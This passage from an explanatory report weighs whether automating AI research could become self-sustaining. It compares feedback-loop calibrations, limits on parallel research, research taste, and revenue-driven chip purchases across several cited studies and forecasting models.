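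This is about 9%, well short of 15%. A self-sustaining acceleration would have required a nearly twelvefold gain over the same 16 points.

The product of the three numbers is 0.56, so each gain in efficiency leads to another a little over half as large. If this feedback loop stayed at that strength, algorithms would eventually improve about 2.3 times as fast as they would without it, but only while the company kept adding people or chips.

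### Assumptions that could reverse the result

The result depends on a few poorly measured numbers. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Gain in research effort per point | Gain needed | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original calibration | 9% | 15% | 0.56 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold | 9% | 7% | 1.18 |
| The whole fourfold gain came with the last 8 of the 16 points | 17% | 15% | 1.13 |
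| The fourfold gain applies only to labor, which has an exponent of 0.55 | 5% | 15% | 0.31 |

The tenfold rate, which covers every stage of training, raises r to 2.1. At that value, the reported fourfold gain would be enough for acceleration. An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably rising. They note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

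The correction in the last row is the hardest to avoid, because research effort also includes compute for experiments, which more productive staff don't increase. The exponent of 0.55 is Redwood Research's guess. With all three changes together, the product is 1.3. The calibration is therefore weak evidence that AI progress had not become self-sustaining by mid-2026, and it provides no evidence that AI progress can't become self-sustaining.

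Another doubtful assumption is that better algorithms raise capability as much as more compute does, since some algorithms, like the Transformer, help most in large training runs. In the extreme case, an algorithm designed for a run ten times as large is useless until the company has the chips for it. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because their companies kept buying chips. If the number of chips were fixed, researchers would have more reason to look for algorithms that suit small runs, as academic laboratories already do.

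AI may also speed up only some parts of the work. Suppose two steps in training each use half the compute, and AI researchers reduce the compute needed for one of them to almost nothing. Training then needs half as much compute, and further work on that step can't help. Progress would speed up for a while and then slow until AI could improve the other step too. Cunningham and colleagues expect such spurts, with the largest gains in work that is easy to check.

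### How many researchers can work at once

Jones's equation puts no limit on how much parallel work can speed up progress. With λ at 0.5, a million times the effort makes progress 1,000 times as fast. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this is implausible. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity within ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, usually over several rounds.

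Trammell therefore proposes that the scarcer of two things limits research effort: the supply of researchers and equipment, or the "parallelization technology" that lets them work at the same time. Examples of this technology include a simulator that lets engineers test many changes to the factory at once and software that coordinates a team of AI agents. Trammell thinks this technology has usually kept up with the number of human researchers, which is why economists could leave it out of their models. It might not keep up if the number of AI researchers grows much faster.

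The outcome depends on how fast the ceiling on useful parallel work rises. The table shows Trammell's three cases applied to a simple version of Jones's equation, with λ at 1 and φ at 0. The table assumes that the supply of AI research grows as A^1.5, that the ceiling already limits research, and that efficiency initially triples each year.

| How fast the ceiling rises | Result | Time to a 1,000-fold gain in efficiency |
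|---|---|---|
| As fast as the supply of AI research (A^1.5) | Progress accelerates as in the usual models | 1.8 years |
| More slowly than that supply, but faster than technology (A^1.2) | Progress accelerates, but less quickly | 3.4 years |
| In step with technology (A) | Growth is steady | 6.3 years |

If the ceiling never rose, the same gain would take about 900 years. These times come from the chosen exponents and are not forecasts. The supply of AI research grows equally fast relative to A in every row, so historical estimates of r alone can't show which row applies. Trammell still considers the estimates informative, because an r below 1 would rule out an explosion from software alone in this model too.

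Part of the limit comes from how long each experiment takes, since a training run consists largely of calculations that have to wait for earlier ones. If a discovery requires twelve week-long experiments, each depending on the result of the one before, it takes twelve weeks no matter how many researchers work on it. More chips allow more such sequences to run at once, but only faster chips or shorter experiments make each sequence finish sooner.

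Ord applies similar reasoning to whole generations of AI systems. In 1985 the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described AI systems that do research and keep doubling the speed of the computers they run on. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if each new generation takes at least three months, at most four fit into a year. Progress could still be faster than exponential, with successive generations improving twofold, fourfold and 16-fold, but it could not become infinite in a finite time.

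The other part of the limit is coordination. A million AI researchers need a million different useful things to do, and each has to learn what the others have found. Trammell expects AI researchers to coordinate better than people, because new copies can start with everything their predecessors knew and can share code and records immediately. Switching from human to AI researchers could therefore raise the limit a great deal, but only once. In METR's experiments with the NanoGPT speedrun, the agents' gains had roughly leveled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, which suggests that the limit is still low for some problems.

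Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. If 20 researchers each have an independent 10% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 88%. If all 20 think alike, the chance is still 10%. Trammell writes that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. Companies may eventually be able to train copies to differ from one another more than people do, but copies now differ much less than people do.

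### Why mathematics divides well

Mathematics should be easier than AI research to divide among many agents, because nobody has to wait for a training run. A long proof consists of many smaller statements, and an agent can prove one of them while others work on the rest. A computer can check each piece, so the agents can rely on one another's results. Combining changes to a training method is harder because two changes that each help on their own may interfere with each other, and somebody has to run another experiment to find out.

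Even in mathematics, agents can divide the work this way only if they know roughly which pieces they need. A mathematician looking for a new proof often can't tell what the second step should be until the first has worked.

### What a more capable researcher is worth

Many models of automated research only add copies of the same AI researcher. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion, and considers it a lower bound, because a company could also make its AI researchers smarter. Cunningham and colleagues include both possibilities with a simple formula:

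effective AI researchers = number of copies × capability^γ

They define capability as e raised to the index score, so one more point is worth as much as multiplying the number of copies by e^γ. (This γ is unrelated to the weight of compute in earlier formulas.) They estimate γ at 0.15 to 0.3, so each point is worth 16% to 35% more copies, and a model that scores ten points higher would be worth between 4.5 and 20 copies of the weaker one. The estimate comes from a 2023 study of how well using more computation to run a model can make up for training it less. The estimate is out of date and combines results from different tasks and generations of models.

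Under this formula, u equals γ multiplied by the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. With γ at 0.3, a company would have to spend just over half its research budget on them to reach the 15% threshold. With γ at 0.15, even spending the whole budget would fall just short. Capability gains that only make each AI researcher equivalent to more copies are therefore unlikely to sustain an acceleration.

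Better algorithms can also reduce the computing power needed to run a model without making it more capable, so more copies can run. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a separate loop, which could push the total above 1 when the main loop alone is below 1. This second loop would add little, though, if agents had already found most of the improvements they could.

More capable researchers may also get more out of each experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn used TasteVal, their test of how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, to add this effect to the calibration. Since December 2025, the efficiency with which leading models use experimental compute has doubled with every 4.6 points on Epoch's index, or about 15% per point. The gain in research effort per point is then:

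u = γ · (share spent on AI researchers) + 0.151 · (share spent on experiments)

Suppose γ is 0.2. If a fully automated laboratory splits its spending evenly between AI researchers and experiments, u is 0.176, which is above the threshold of 0.154. If human researchers, AI researchers and experiments each take a third, u is only 0.117. So progress could slow down while a laboratory still pays human researchers, but speed up once it no longer does.

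This calculation assumes that TasteVal's results apply to research at the scale of the largest models, where experiments take thousands of chips instead of one. It also assumes that models will keep improving at the recent rate. Before December 2025, the efficiency doubled only every 15.7 points, and at that rate the fully automated laboratory in the example would fall short too.

Research taste has an even larger role in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts when AI will fully automate coding and when it will far surpass people at nearly all thinking (superintelligence). In this model, better taste alone can produce runaway progress after coding is automated, if taste improves fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Settings chosen by Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's developers, led to this outcome in 51% of simulations. When Jaffe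 and Sherburn replaced the assumed rate of improvement in taste with their own, the share rose to 88% and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call these results naive extrapolations, which assume that skill at choosing problems improves as fast as the skills TasteVal measures.

Not all forecasts of large gains depend on exceptional research taste. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses 8 parameters instead of the AI Futures Model's 33 and leaves out superhuman taste. Most of its simulations still show 300 to 3,000 times as much research output by 2035. But it assumes that computing power keeps growing at its current rate, so it doesn't forecast what AI researchers could do with a fixed stock of chips.

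### Tasks that copies cannot do

Karthik Tadepalli, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to treating capability as only a multiplier, because enough weak researchers could then always replace a strong one. Tadepalli argues that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model instead divides research into tasks. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of compute. In this model, the number of human researchers and the compute for running AI are fixed.

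In this model, progress keeps accelerating only if AI's efficiency and capability both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks almost instantly, but the tasks that people must still do limit research. With Tadepalli's preferred setting, unlimited copies of the AI would raise research effort at most sixfold if AI could do half the tasks, and about 370-fold if it could do 90%. If only capability improves, a laboratory has to spread the same amount of AI labor over more tasks, so one with 1,000 people and AI labor equal to another 3,000 could never do the work of more than 4,000 people.

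Tadepalli estimates separate returns for efficiency and capability, both of which must be above 1. The efficiency return is the growth of efficiency divided by the growth of research staff. It is 1.07, because the compute needed to run AI at a fixed level of performance has been falling about 2.5-fold a year while staff has grown 2.4-fold. The capability return is 3.45. In simulations that varied the inputs within plausible ranges, both returns were above 1 in 49% of runs, and the efficiency return was the lower of the two in 80%.

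The estimated return for efficiency is too close to 1 to be conclusive. If research effort has tripled each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, the return falls to 0.84. Tadepalli finds that the rate of efficiency growth accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

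The estimate of the capability return is less certain than it looks. Tadepalli infers how much research AI can do from the length of tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. He assumes that each time this length doubles, AI can do 60% of the work that only people could do before. That figure comes from the mix of short and long tasks in METR's tests, not from records of how researchers spend their time. Tests also tend to leave out work that is hard to score, such as choosing a research question, which AI researchers have done worst at so far. If such work makes up much of research, capability could be the tighter limit after all.

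Tadepalli also leaves out compute for experiments, which would make an explosion less likely if included, and AI that is better than the best people at choosing research directions, which would make one more likely.

### When revenue buys more chips

All these conditions hold computing power constant, but a company with better models can earn more and buy more chips. It can use the chips to train larger models and run more experiments and AI researchers. This would speed up progress, although acceleration that depends on a growing stock of chips doesn't count as self-sustaining in the strict sense.

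Cunningham and colleagues extend their condition by adding the strength of this economic loop to that of the research loop. Suppose each point on Epoch's index raises a company's revenue by 5%, its purchases of chips grow in proportion, and chips make up two thirds of its research spending. With the other numbers from the original calibration:

| Loop | Calculation | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Better models do more research | 0.087 × 6.5 | 0.56 |
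| Revenue buys chips for training | 0.05 × 6.5 | 0.33 |
| Revenue buys chips for research | 0.05 × 6.5 × 2/3 | 0.22 |
| Total | | 1.11 |

The total is above 1, although the research loop alone is far below 1. With these assumptions, revenue would have to rise by only about 4% per point.

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year. A threefold rise over 16 points would be 7% per point, which is more than enough. But much of that growth may have come from customers discovering what existing models could do, or from companies taking customers from each other. Companies have also paid for most of their chips with investors' money, which depends on expected revenue and can disappear quickly. And one company can buy twice as many chips at the market price, but the whole industry can't until manufacturers build more factories.

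*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) studies these loops for the whole economy. The loops include the help that research in one sector gives to another, as when better software helps engineers design chips, and the extra research that a richer economy can pay for. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on recent trends, full automation of software research and only 5% automation in other sectors led within six years to a singularity, the point at which output in the model becomes infinite. Bottlenecks did not prevent this as long as AI took over new tasks quickly enough.

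The economic loop depends on AI being useful outside the laboratory. Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI could become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at other work, and customers would have little reason to pay more for it. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three years.

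The economic loop is also slower than the research loop. A company can start using a better algorithm within days, but it has to wait for factories, power plants and data centers before it can use new chips. Local opposition can add to the delay. According to figures Cunningham and colleagues cite, developers canceled at least 20 US data center projects in the first three months of 2026 after residents objected.
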